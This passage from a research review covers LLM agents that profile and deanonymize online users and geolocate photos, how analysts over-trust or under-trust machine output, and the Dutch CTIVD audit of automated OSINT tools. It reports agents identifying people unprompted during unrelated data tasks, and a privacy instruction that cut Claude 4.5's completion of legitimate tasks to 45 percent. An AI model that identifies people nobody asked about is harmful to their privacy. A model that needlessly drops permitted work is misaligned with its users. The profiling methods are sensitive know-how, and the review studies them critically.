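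In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built AutoProfiler, in which four LLM agents gather a person's posts, extract facts and resolve contradictions. The system has no fixed list of attributes. It produced an average of 86 facts per person for 250 very active Reddit users, and more than half of the facts were sensitive, such as those about health or family. Fewer than 5 percent of the users had revealed an explicit identifier.

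Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the facts by hand and accepted every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was nearly all of them. But they had no independent record of these users' lives. If someone had lied about his job, the system could have recorded the lie as fact and the researchers could have accepted it.

In another test, Du and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented people whose details they knew in advance. They compared AutoProfiler with Staab and colleagues' method, running both on GPT-4, and with an older tool that recognises names and other personal details in text.

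| Attribute | Older tool | Staab and colleagues' method | AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21% | 69% | 81% |
| Location | 30% | 80% | 88% |
| Occupation | 41% | 74% | 95% |
| Income | 26% | 67% | 76% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 added two to four points to AutoProfiler's scores. Most of the improvement over the older tool came from using a language model at all, and dividing the work among agents helped most with inferring occupation. But invented people may be easier to profile than real ones, because whoever wrote their comments was trying to express a profile.

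### Finding the person behind an account

A profile becomes much more dangerous once it has a name attached. Linking an account to a person is a form of entity resolution in which one of the records has no name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They used an LLM to remove links, usernames and other direct identifiers, then gave what was left to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for a recall of 67 percent and a precision of 90 percent, and declined to answer for most of the rest.

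The same agent found only nine of 36 people who had posted in a forum about software careers, again with 90 percent precision. It found 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, with 72 percent precision. The results depend heavily on how distinctive people's posts are. All of these people had made their identities public, and the stripped profiles still contained employers, universities and the names of colleagues. People who wanted to stay hidden would probably have shared less, so the agent would probably find a smaller share of them, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge.

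In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing identifying details, so the scientists had reason to expect some privacy. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works and, in some cases, to a single person. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 interviewees and judged two further matches to be wrong. The scientists did not confirm either set of results.

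Older methods could already link records if the data was structured. In 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a version of this test with pools of 1,000 users. When the searcher knew eight of a person's ratings, the old method and the newer models all succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time, the old method 56 to 60 percent and Claude 4.5 53 percent.

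The gap is far wider for ordinary writing. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 percent precision, their LLM system found 45.1 percent of the matches, while an adapted version of the 2008 method found 0.1 percent. The older method worked only from 332 listed attributes, such as programming languages and employers, so it could not use most of what people had written.

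Ko and colleagues also used search histories that AOL released in 2006 with the users' names removed. They chose 40 histories rich in clues, and an agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Those users could hardly have anticipated such a search in 2006.

### Larger pools and missing people

A wrong match attributes one real person's posts to another, so the precision of a system's matches matters more than its average accuracy over all accounts. Lermen and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed level of precision. They tested two versions of their LinkedIn system on pools of different sizes. One version picks the account whose summary is most similar to the profile, and the other also has an LLM compare the most likely candidates.

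| Accounts in the pool | Recall, similarity only | Recall, with LLM comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| 89,000 | 27% | 55% |
| 1 million (projected) | 12% | 45% |
| 100 million (projected) | 0% | 27% |

Precision is 90 percent throughout. With LLM comparison, recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. The last two rows are extrapolated from that trend, which may not hold in pools a thousand times larger than any in the test.

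The difficulty of identifying someone depends on how similar the candidates are as well as how many there are. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether models could pick a scientific paper's author from five researchers in the same field, given only the title and abstract. Two older open models were right 40 to 42 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. When the four wrong candidates came from a source that supplied more similar researchers, the models had to name more possible authors and still included the true one less often. A thousand accounts belonging to people in one profession may therefore be harder to tell apart than 10,000 strangers.

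People who have written more are also easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues divided the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users by forum and tried to match the two halves of each user's activity, using only opinions about films. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten in both. Splitting accounts means the correct matches are known, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's public and secret accounts.

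In all of these matching tests, the right person was somewhere in the pool. Outside a test, the person may not be there at all. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Here *π* is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool. Of those accounts, the system matches a share *T* correctly and a share *W* wrongly. Of the accounts without a match, the system still gives a name for a share *F*.

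If *T* is 50 percent, *W* is 2 percent and *F* is 1 percent, precision is 96 percent when every account has a match. It drops to 33 percent when one account in 100 has a match, and to 0.5 percent when one in 10,000 does. Precision fell for the same reason in the search of a million accounts.

Lermen and colleagues calculate that, even if only one in 10,000 accounts has a match, their method could find at least 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. That would require the system to name someone for no more than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. They tested 5,000 such accounts, far too few to measure so low an error rate. If the real rate were one in 10,000, precision would be about 8 percent.

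### Recognising a writer from one text

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without searching a pool of candidates, because they learned about that person in training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) tested this with about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020 and never made public. Claude Fable 5.2, given one review at a time and no web access, named the right author for 55 percent of them. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, gives figures of 22 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

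Conference reviewers are unusually exposed to identification, since most have published papers under their own names. Among Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year, Fable 5.2 matched 69 percent of comments to the right username. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes a figure of 31 percent from the research for recent Reddit comments in general. Matching a comment to a username does not by itself reveal the user's legal name. These percentages are also shares of all texts, not of the texts for which the model offered an answer. If Fable 5.2 offered a name for every review, it named the wrong person 45 percent of the time.

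### Locating photographs

General-purpose models have improved quickly at working out where someone took a picture. Early in 2025, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that many of them had a median error of less than 300 km on Google Street View images. That June, Bellingcat gave 20 models 25 travel photographs each and compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

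*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested geolocation on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs with no famous landmarks or location data. Most came from existing collections, and eight members of the research group contributed 46 of their own. With web search, Gemini-3-Flash placed 26 percent of the photographs within 1 km of their true location and 58 percent within 25 km. Its median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a few guesses were thousands of kilometres off.

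*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined five standard photo-location tests. In four, between 56 and 98 percent of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that specialised systems learn from or search. Such a system can succeed by recognising a photographer's camera and habits instead of the place, and this flaw affects comparisons with older methods.

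In one test, a specialised system called GeoRanker placed 33 percent of pictures within 1 km of where they were taken. Its database contained hundreds of the test pictures, and when the researchers removed these along with a random selection of others, its score fell to 25 percent. When they instead removed all pictures by the test photographers, it fell to 12 percent. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general model that did not use the database, scored 24 percent throughout. The original test would therefore have made Gemini look like the smaller threat to privacy. The larger drop also points to a privacy risk, since someone who has posted many pictures with known locations may be easier to locate from the next one.

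Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes an experiment in which models identified places more reliably than dates, and dates more reliably than photographers. Once a model had the place wrong, it often got the date and the photographer wrong too.

### What a profile costs

With GPT-4, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 per person. Du and colleagues estimated that a human profiler would need about an hour for the same work. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 on each attempt to name a forum user, and Shi and colleagues spent 12 to 18 cents per photograph. These research costs are for particular models and exclude salaries and the work of building the systems.

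Profiling 10,000 people at AutoProfiler's rate would cost $5,900. An analyst who spent an hour on each profile would need about five years of full-time work. Lermen and colleagues use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people had when identifying them was possible but too expensive to do widely. They think models mostly use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. The lower cost makes more people worth investigating.

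Checking the results still takes a lot of analysts' time. In the Hacker News test, the agent's searches cost at most about $1,350 and produced 251 names, of which 25 were wrong. To find those 25, an analyst would have to check all 251. McKeown and colleagues' analysts took at least two hours to investigate each person, and at two hours each the checking would take about 500 hours. An organisation therefore gets most of the savings only if it is willing to skip the checking.

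### When nobody asked for a name

An agent may also identify people while doing other work. Ko and colleagues created pairs of small data tables about invented people, one with identities and one without. Each table had ten records, and exactly one person appeared in both. When the researchers asked an innocent question about the data, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77 percent of cases, o4-mini in 40 percent and GPT-5 in 13 percent. When they asked for the match directly, Claude 4.5 identified the person in 92 percent of cases, o4-mini in 48 percent and GPT-5 in 85 percent.

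The same models would probably succeed less often on real data sets, because these are larger and may contain no match. Even so, an office could end up with identities that no analyst requested.

### Defences for individuals

The simplest way to protect text is to mask names, places and numbers. When Staab and colleagues did this with a commercial tool, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring writers' locations fell from 86 to 55 percent. Masking worked best on the easiest cases, where writers had stated the fact outright. On the hardest cases, accuracy fell by only eight points, because the clues lay in slang and context. Du and colleagues similarly masked tweets by public figures, and GPT-4 could still name 92 percent of the writers from AutoProfiler's profiles. However, GPT-4 could limit its guesses to famous people, which made the task much easier than identifying a private citizen.

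Misleading posts may not protect people much either. When Du and colleagues replaced a tenth of each invented person's comments with other people's, AutoProfiler's accuracy fell only slightly. Rewriting a text with a language model could remove more clues than masking does, but Lermen and colleagues note that the rewritten text can still reveal who wrote it.

Photographs are easier to protect, at least before anyone posts them. Shi and colleagues' tool, GeoShift, changes a few small details so that a picture appears to come from somewhere else. For about 6 cents per picture, it reduced the share of pictures that Gemini-3-Flash placed within 1 km of their true location from 26 to 4 percent. A cheaper version using an open model reduced it to 9 percent. For GPT-5-mini, GeoShift cut the share from 17 to 2 percent, while removing clues cut it only to 11 percent.

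Stronger attacks reduce the benefit of image defences like GeoShift. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tests another such defence against an attacker that combined several models. The attacker placed 70 percent of unprotected cases within 25 km of the true location, and 33 percent of protected ones. Tools like GeoShift also create a problem for honest investigators, because they add false evidence to pictures that investigators may later need to verify.

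The models' refusals offered little protection in 2023. In tests by Staab and colleagues, Google's models refused 10.7 percent of requests, often apparently because the comments mentioned sensitive subjects. Anthropic's refused 2.8 percent and the others refused none. Ko and colleagues later explicitly instructed models to protect privacy, then asked them to find a specified person in the anonymous table. The table shows how often the models found the person and how often they completed their assigned task.

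| Model | Person identified, before | After | Task completed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |
| Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |

An agency could use such an instruction to restrain its own agents, although with Claude 4.5 it would lose a good deal of legitimate work. The instruction has no effect on users who leave it out. Lermen and colleagues doubt that model providers can reliably block deanonymisation, because the steps involved look like ordinary summarising and searching.

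They also suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can collect user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports, but they did not measure the effect of any of these. Such limits may help, since their film results showed that people were much harder to match when less of their writing was available. The limits would not affect text that others have already copied, or remove what a model learned about a writer in training, which in Iyyer's experiment was enough to identify new work.

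## Studies of how analysts check machine output

Agencies that use automated OSINT often say that an analyst reviews the results. The review protects people only if the analyst notices when the software is wrong. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

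Automation bias can lead someone to act on a wrong answer, which researchers call an error of commission. An analyst makes one if she accepts the profile that attributes the dealer's account to Tarn Valley Pumps. Automation bias can also lead to an error of omission, which is missing something because the machine did not flag it. An analyst relying on GPT-4o in the triage test of *CyberThreat-Eval* would have missed one relevant article.

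People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Suppose software answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A reviewer corrects six of the ten errors but also overrules five of the correct answers. The final report then contains nine errors, only one fewer than without the review. If the software had made 30 errors, a reviewer who corrected and overruled answers at the same rates would have cut them to about 16. As software improves, reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it, or the review will stop helping.

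### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. Participants practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an adviser gave a recommendation and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

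Participants switched after 23 percent of recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who knew a little about AI would rely on it more than those who knew nothing or a great deal. The table shows the estimated chance of switching after advice from an AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
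| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (using AI or programming) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The results fit the prediction, but only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the estimate for the highest level of knowledge is based on very little data. Switching is not necessarily a mistake, since the adviser may be right. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose with their background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

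Most participants could barely do the task alone. In practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would average 2.5. People that unsure have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence about novices than about analysts who know their subject. Participants with perfect practice scores switched after 18 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

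Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the comparison group. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

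Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people discounted good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably much too high. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so they must often have agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted everyone who kept an answer as rejecting the advice, including people whose answer already matched it.

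Distrust of machine output can still do great harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. The cadets were relying on a description that had no connection with the adviser's accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. An analyst who trusts a vendor's claims about testing could make the same mistake.

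### Checking claims that an AI has already judged

Fact-checking is closer to an OSINT analyst's work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested people who used an AI fact-checker to help them judge whether claims were true. The results below show how often people were right, with and without the evidence the AI had gathered, on claims where the AI had fairly low confidence.

| | Baseline | With the AI's evidence only |
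|---|---|---|
| When the AI's verdict was correct | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| When the AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

Of the forms of help tested in the experiment, only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Some other forms helped most when the AI was right but also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve overall accuracy. Even with the evidence alone, people misjudged 36 percent of the claims that the AI had got wrong.

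The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had a more favourable view of AI and when a correction took extra effort. Analysts are therefore likely to accept more false matches if they can accept a match with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

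Reliable software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better language models may therefore make fewer errors while analysts catch a smaller share of them. Total errors could still fall, but an office should not assume its reviewers will stay as alert as they were with a worse tool.

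### What people say about their own checking

Surveys and interviews cover real work, but they depend on people describing it accurately. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used generative AI at work at least weekly. The respondents gave 936 usable examples of tasks and said they had thought critically in 555 of them, or 59 percent. They reported critical thinking more often when they were confident that they could do the task themselves or judge the AI's output, and less often when they were confident that the AI could do the task.

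Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, point out that confidence in the AI for the particular task predicted the answers, but general trust in generative AI did not. That confidence may sometimes have been justified, since a routine email needs less scrutiny than a claim about a person's identity.

In describing what they did, 114 respondents mentioned comparing the AI's output with outside sources, but only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited. These counts include only what people chose to write about, so others may have had the same habits. Lee and colleagues had also shown everyone examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have encouraged some people to report more of it. Those who had not thought critically gave reasons such as time pressure, believing it was not part of their job, and not knowing the subject well enough to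 improve the answer.

There seems to be no comparable survey of how OSINT analysts check the output of language models. For *Compete, Collaborate, Investigate* (2022), Belghith, Venkatagiri and Luther interviewed 14 expert OSINT investigators, whose cases included human rights abuses, missing people and child trafficking. At least eight said that newcomers paid too much attention to tools. One complained that beginners "don't learn the tradecraft behind it". Another said that APIs changed so often that manual work was more useful, and that investigators who relied on tools ended up with faulty data.

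The interviews ended in January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the experts' complaint that beginners rely on software predates the current tools. Belghith and colleagues did not test whether beginners who liked tools did worse work, or whether the experts had been any different when they started.

### The dispute over lost skills

Dekens, who defended automated tools against blanket bans, has since become an outspoken critic of how analysts use AI. He teaches OSINT courses and says he uses several chatbots every day. In *The slow collapse of critical thinking in OSINT due to AI*, Dekens (2026) describes analysts who first ask a chatbot to translate a post, then let it draft their reports, and eventually depend on it for leads.

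*OSINT anno 2026*, a Dutch article published in WINMAG Pro in June, argues that people mistake polished AI summaries for validated understanding. An analyst reading raw posts may notice a street sign in the wrong language or a date that does not fit. A fluent summary can leave these details out, and because it reads like finished analysis, the analyst may not realise that anything is missing. In the article's example, the AI finds a tank in a satellite picture, while a person notices that the shadows do not match the claimed time of day.

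Dekens also writes that new analysts lack basic skills, and he expects experienced ones to lose theirs because they no longer practise. He divides the profession into "tool operators", who often cannot explain a conclusion without the machine, and "thinking analysts", who use AI to work faster but still consult primary sources directly.

Dekens relies mainly on his own observations, the survey by Lee and colleagues, and three invented scenarios. In one, a chatbot places a protest photograph in Paris although the signs are Belgian, and the analyst moves on without checking. Such failures are plausible, because some of Gemini's guesses in the photo-location tests were thousands of kilometres off. But Dekens does not say how often analysts accept such answers, and he offers no test of their skills before and after they began using AI.

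Dekens also reads too much into the survey. He writes that high trust in generative AI "consistently led to reduced critical thinking", but Lee and colleagues found only an association between higher confidence in the AI for a specific task and less critical thinking. He says users assumed the AI had already validated its sources, yet more than a third of respondents described checking its output against outside sources.

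Other research gives his argument some support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work in which people given fluent AI assistance had a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's older argument that automating routine tasks deprives people of the practice they need to handle exceptions. Neither proves that OSINT analysts have become less skilled, but both suggest how they could lose skill without noticing.

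Supporters of automation argue that it leaves more time for judgement. Toddington International's *AI, OSINT and the Road to 2027* (2026), published by a company that trains investigators, says AI can help with research, translation and comparison and so extend what people can do. It also says trained professionals should remain accountable and verify the output where necessary. The practitioner who hoped to save 80 percent of analysts' time by automating clicking and formatting made a similar case. Both sources, like Dekens, offer opinions rather than measurements.

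Respondents to Lee and colleagues' survey generally found that AI reduced the effort of thinking through a task, but some of the effort moved from gathering information to verifying it. Whether analysts gain time for judgement also depends on their managers. If an office responds to faster drafting by giving analysts twice as many questions, they may have less time to think about each one than before.

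Some people inside the intelligence agencies worry instead that analysts will use AI tools too little. Favere (2024), in *Debating Open Source*, drew on 15 years at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise and its predecessor. She called AI-enabled OSINT a "shiny object" that deserves "healthy skepticism". But she also cited Emily Harding's view that analysts' likely unwillingness to adopt AI tools is a critical barrier to change. Analysts in one office may trust the software too much while those in another barely use it.

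### Remedies that researchers have tested

People check an AI's answers better when they see the evidence than when they read a persuasive explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers against a document with the document alone, with passages selected by a search program, or with an explanation written by a language model. Passages and explanations both saved time, but people who saw explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at spotting the wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple questions, while reading the whole document may be more accurate for complex ones.

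Selected passages can still mislead. In the pump example, the trade directory entry would support the wrong answer without pointing the analyst to the company's website. Passages also help only if the analyst reads them. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), earlier studies found that few people actively inspected the sources behind an AI's answers. Putting a passage beside the claim it supports may therefore work better than adding a link.

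Explanations may be more useful when they say why the system is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes these from explanations of the verdict itself. In the pump example, an explanation of the verdict might read "the directory lists this account as the company's", and an explanation of the uncertainty might read "the directory may have copied this from the account's own profile". Earlier studies suggest that uncertainty explanations can reduce over-reliance by drawing attention to inconsistencies. Such explanations would not help when the model is wrong but shows no uncertainty.

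A simple label has a much smaller effect. In the full sample of 9,000 people, describing the AI adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. A warning that a tool is experimental is therefore unlikely to make most people check its output much more carefully.

The evidence is better for making people think before they see the answer. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people who had to wait for the AI's output or interact with it accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who received simple explanations. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, and that explanations help when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study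 of AI-assisted writing, notes that explanations alone do not solve the problem.

Dekens similarly recommends that analysts try a task themselves before seeing the machine's answer, such as locating a photograph by hand before asking an AI, or writing a summary before reading the machine's. The aircraft experiments suggest that this gives only limited protection. Everyone in them had to answer before seeing the advice, yet members of the public still switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 18 percent of the easier rounds with bad advice. The method also takes up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. An office might reserve it for the findings that would do the most damage if they were wrong, such as a match between an account and a named person.

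The evidence that training helps is weaker. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public. But they did not compare cadets who had taken a course with cadets who had not. The cadets also volunteered, and they took part three years after the public, when chatbots had become common. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with a middling background in AI changed their answers most, so it is possible that a short introduction to AI increases over-reliance.

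The experts whom Belghith and colleagues interviewed preferred to train beginners through practice. They guided beginners through investigations step by step and ran contests in which competitors explained to each other how they had found an answer. This seems a sensible way to teach people to question a source, but the interviews did not measure how well it works with AI.

### Professionals under time pressure

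None of the participants in these experiments were doing an intelligence analyst's job. The aircraft task gave people a few seconds, with no chance to open another source or ask a colleague. This is somewhat like rushing through a list of alerts, but very different from spending two hours researching one person. An analyst also knows more about her subject than someone recruited from an online panel, and she may have to defend her conclusion to a supervisor. Both could make her more careful.

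Other conditions could make an analyst less careful. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under heavy mental load. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), AI-generated content is adding to the load on OSINT analysts, who have to work out what is real before they can interpret it. A remedy that helps a volunteer judge a single claim may therefore fail for an analyst on the two-hundredth alert of a shift. Because the experiments tested lay people, they cannot show whether an analyst's expertise outweighs fatigue.

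Self-reports have a different limitation. Even an analyst who describes her habits honestly will not mention a false statement she believed, because she does not know it was false.

Observed failures by professionals are therefore valuable, even when they involve fake material rather than a machine's conclusions. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* reports that major international newsrooms validated convincing fabricated footage, and gives Israel's video of its strike on Evin Prison as an example. Experienced people with their own verification methods can evidently be fooled. Estimating how often this happens would also require a count of the fakes that the same newsrooms caught.

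## What audits and legal rules show about accountability

If an analyst misses a machine's mistake, a court, regulator or committee may still catch it later, provided the office kept a record and that body has the right to read it. Few such bodies have published a detailed review of automated OSINT. One that has is the Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD), which checks whether the country's civilian (AIVD) and military (MIVD) intelligence services obey the law. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the committee has direct access to the services' computer systems, and their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary.

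### The Dutch audit and its limits

The CTIVD's *Automated OSINT* (2021, report 74) covers the period from 1 June 2020 to 31 March 2021. The committee asked whether the two services understood their automated tools and the origin of the data behind them well enough to comply with the Dutch intelligence law of 2017. It interviewed staff, read internal policies and instructions, and studied commercial products. Ministers sent the report to parliament on 8 February 2022 (CTIVD, 2022).

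The committee examined tools and sources but not individual operations, so it did not establish whether any particular search was lawful or whether its results were correct. It chose this scope because an exploratory inquiry had found that the services gave too little thought to the law when they acquired the tools, which made unlawful use "highly likely". Staff also did not always log open-source searches that produced no results. Without those entries, the committee could not check whether staff had asked for authorisation when the law required it.

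An officer who looks up a former partner misuses the tool and invades that person's privacy even if nothing comes up. Leaving searches that find nothing out of the log also makes errors harder to trace, because a later reader cannot tell whether an analyst found no link between two people or never looked for one.

### What a single query could reach

The tools attracted the services partly because one query could search hundreds of sources at once. They also gave access to data that an analyst with a browser would probably never see. Much of it came in vendors' composite data sets, which can hold billions of data points.

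Some of this material is scraped, meaning that software copied it from social media, forums or markets on the dark web. A scraped collection can preserve a post after its author deletes it. Other material records cryptocurrency transactions.

Leaked data usually comes from a hack in which someone steals a company's customer file and publishes or sells it. A vendor then adds the file to a searchable collection. Such a file may connect a name to a telephone number, an email address and an old username, so it is very useful for entity resolution. The people in it never chose to make those details public. Since March 2019, Dutch criminal law has prohibited passing on data from a non-public source and trading in stolen data. The CTIVD took the prohibition as a sign of how Dutch society views copying such data, which the services should weigh when deciding whether a search is justified. It did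 not conclude that the services could never consult leaked data.

Advertising location data comes from ordinary phone apps. When an app has space for an advertisement, the companies bidding to fill it may receive the phone's location and an identifying code. Data brokers collect and sell these records, and an OSINT vendor can buy them for its tool. Although the code is not a name, anyone with the records can soon identify the owner of a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office.

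An agency that buys a tool may be unable to find out how the vendor assembled its data. The CTIVD notes that vendors can be reluctant to explain this, and that some sell their data only together with their software. An agency that builds its own tool will know its functions and sources, but building one takes specialist knowledge, time and money. An agency that buys a finished product has limited influence even over what the product logs, so its ability to account for its searches depends partly on the vendor's design.

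### What the services failed to assess

The committee concluded that neither service understood the tools and sources well enough to ensure that it complied with the law. Dutch law requires any intrusion on privacy to be proportionate to its purpose. Nobody can judge that without knowing whether a tool searches newspaper articles or the movements of people's phones.

Before using the tools, the services had considered how useful they would be and whether a search could expose their staff or reveal whom they were investigating. The committee was satisfied with this security work, but neither service had similarly assessed the effect on the people in the data. Staff could consider proportionality when they decided which results to copy, but the committee thought the services needed to assess it before anyone used the tools.

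Dutch law also requires authorisation for "systematic" collection. A search is systematic if the service can reasonably foresee that it will produce a "more or less complete view of certain aspects of an individual's private life". The CTIVD's *Toetsingskader bij het toezichtsrapport Automated OSINT* (2021), the legal framework for report 74, lists factors that help to decide this, including the amount and variety of data, whether people meant it for a wide audience, and whether an analyst searches by hand or uses a tool that combines results automatically.

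A minister or the head of the service grants authorisation for up to three months at a time, and the head may delegate the decision to staff. This is an internal check rather than outside oversight.

The committee reports that from July 2020 to March 2021 the MIVD used its power of systematic collection with an automated tool 73 times, and the AIVD used it once. Elsewhere, the committee says its review began in June. The MIVD's open-source department used the tools as part of its standard work, while the AIVD was still testing whether they were worth having, so the difference does not show that the AIVD was more careful. The counts also exclude searches that a service did not consider systematic, and one authorisation could cover several people.

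Both services had wrongly defined which searches needed authorisation. AIVD policy held that a single query of a target's name was never systematic, although one such query could reveal much of a person's private life. The MIVD exempted "business information" about "fighters", such as their methods and contacts. The committee found no legal basis for this exception, and the MIVD removed it during the review. Until the services corrected these policies, staff could have followed their instructions and still failed to request an authorisation they needed.

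### Checks on the results

The CTIVD found better practice after a search had run. When staff doubted a result, they compared it with another tool or data source, and in their reports they recorded the sources of whatever they copied. The committee called this constructive but insufficient, because the services had not assessed beforehand how reliable and accurate the underlying data was.

Comparing two tools proves little if both vendors bought the same leaked file. In the pump example, an analyst could tell that the trade directory was a copy by reading two public pages, but she may have no way to detect such copying inside a composite data set.

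The services did comply with Article 60 of the Dutch intelligence law, which forbids them to act against a person solely because of an automated analysis. A member of staff wrote a report on the results, often using other information as well, and only that report could lead to action. The committee considered this lawful.

Both services therefore had a person between the software and the decision, but the committee thought neither service understood the software well enough. A ban on fully automated decisions ensures that a person is involved, but not that they can tell a good match from a bad one.

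The committee recommended that the legislature provide a clearer legal basis with safeguards, since lawmakers had not had such tools in mind when they wrote the 2017 law. It also recommended that the services consider the law as well as usefulness when choosing tools, preferably under a joint policy. It offered to work out a temporary assessment framework with the services.

### The pilot and the missing list

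The services started a pilot in November 2022 to develop that framework, according to a Dutch government letter to parliament, *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2023). The committee (CTIVD) reported the results to ministers on 11 October 2023 in *Uitkomsten pilot afweging tools OSINT* (2023).

The trade publication Computable (2023) reported that the services had become more aware of the risks and had drawn up a framework for recognising and assessing them. The committee now wanted them to take measures to reduce those risks for every tool used in the intelligence process. It also wanted a complete, regularly updated list of the tools, and gave the services twelve weeks.

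In reply, the interior and defence ministers said the services would start work but would first discuss priorities, phases and a feasible deadline with the committee (de Jonge and Ollongren, 2023). The complete list was also still to be discussed. Nearly two years after adopting report 74, the committee was still asking for a basic inventory. Without one, neither managers nor auditors could be sure they had assessed every tool.

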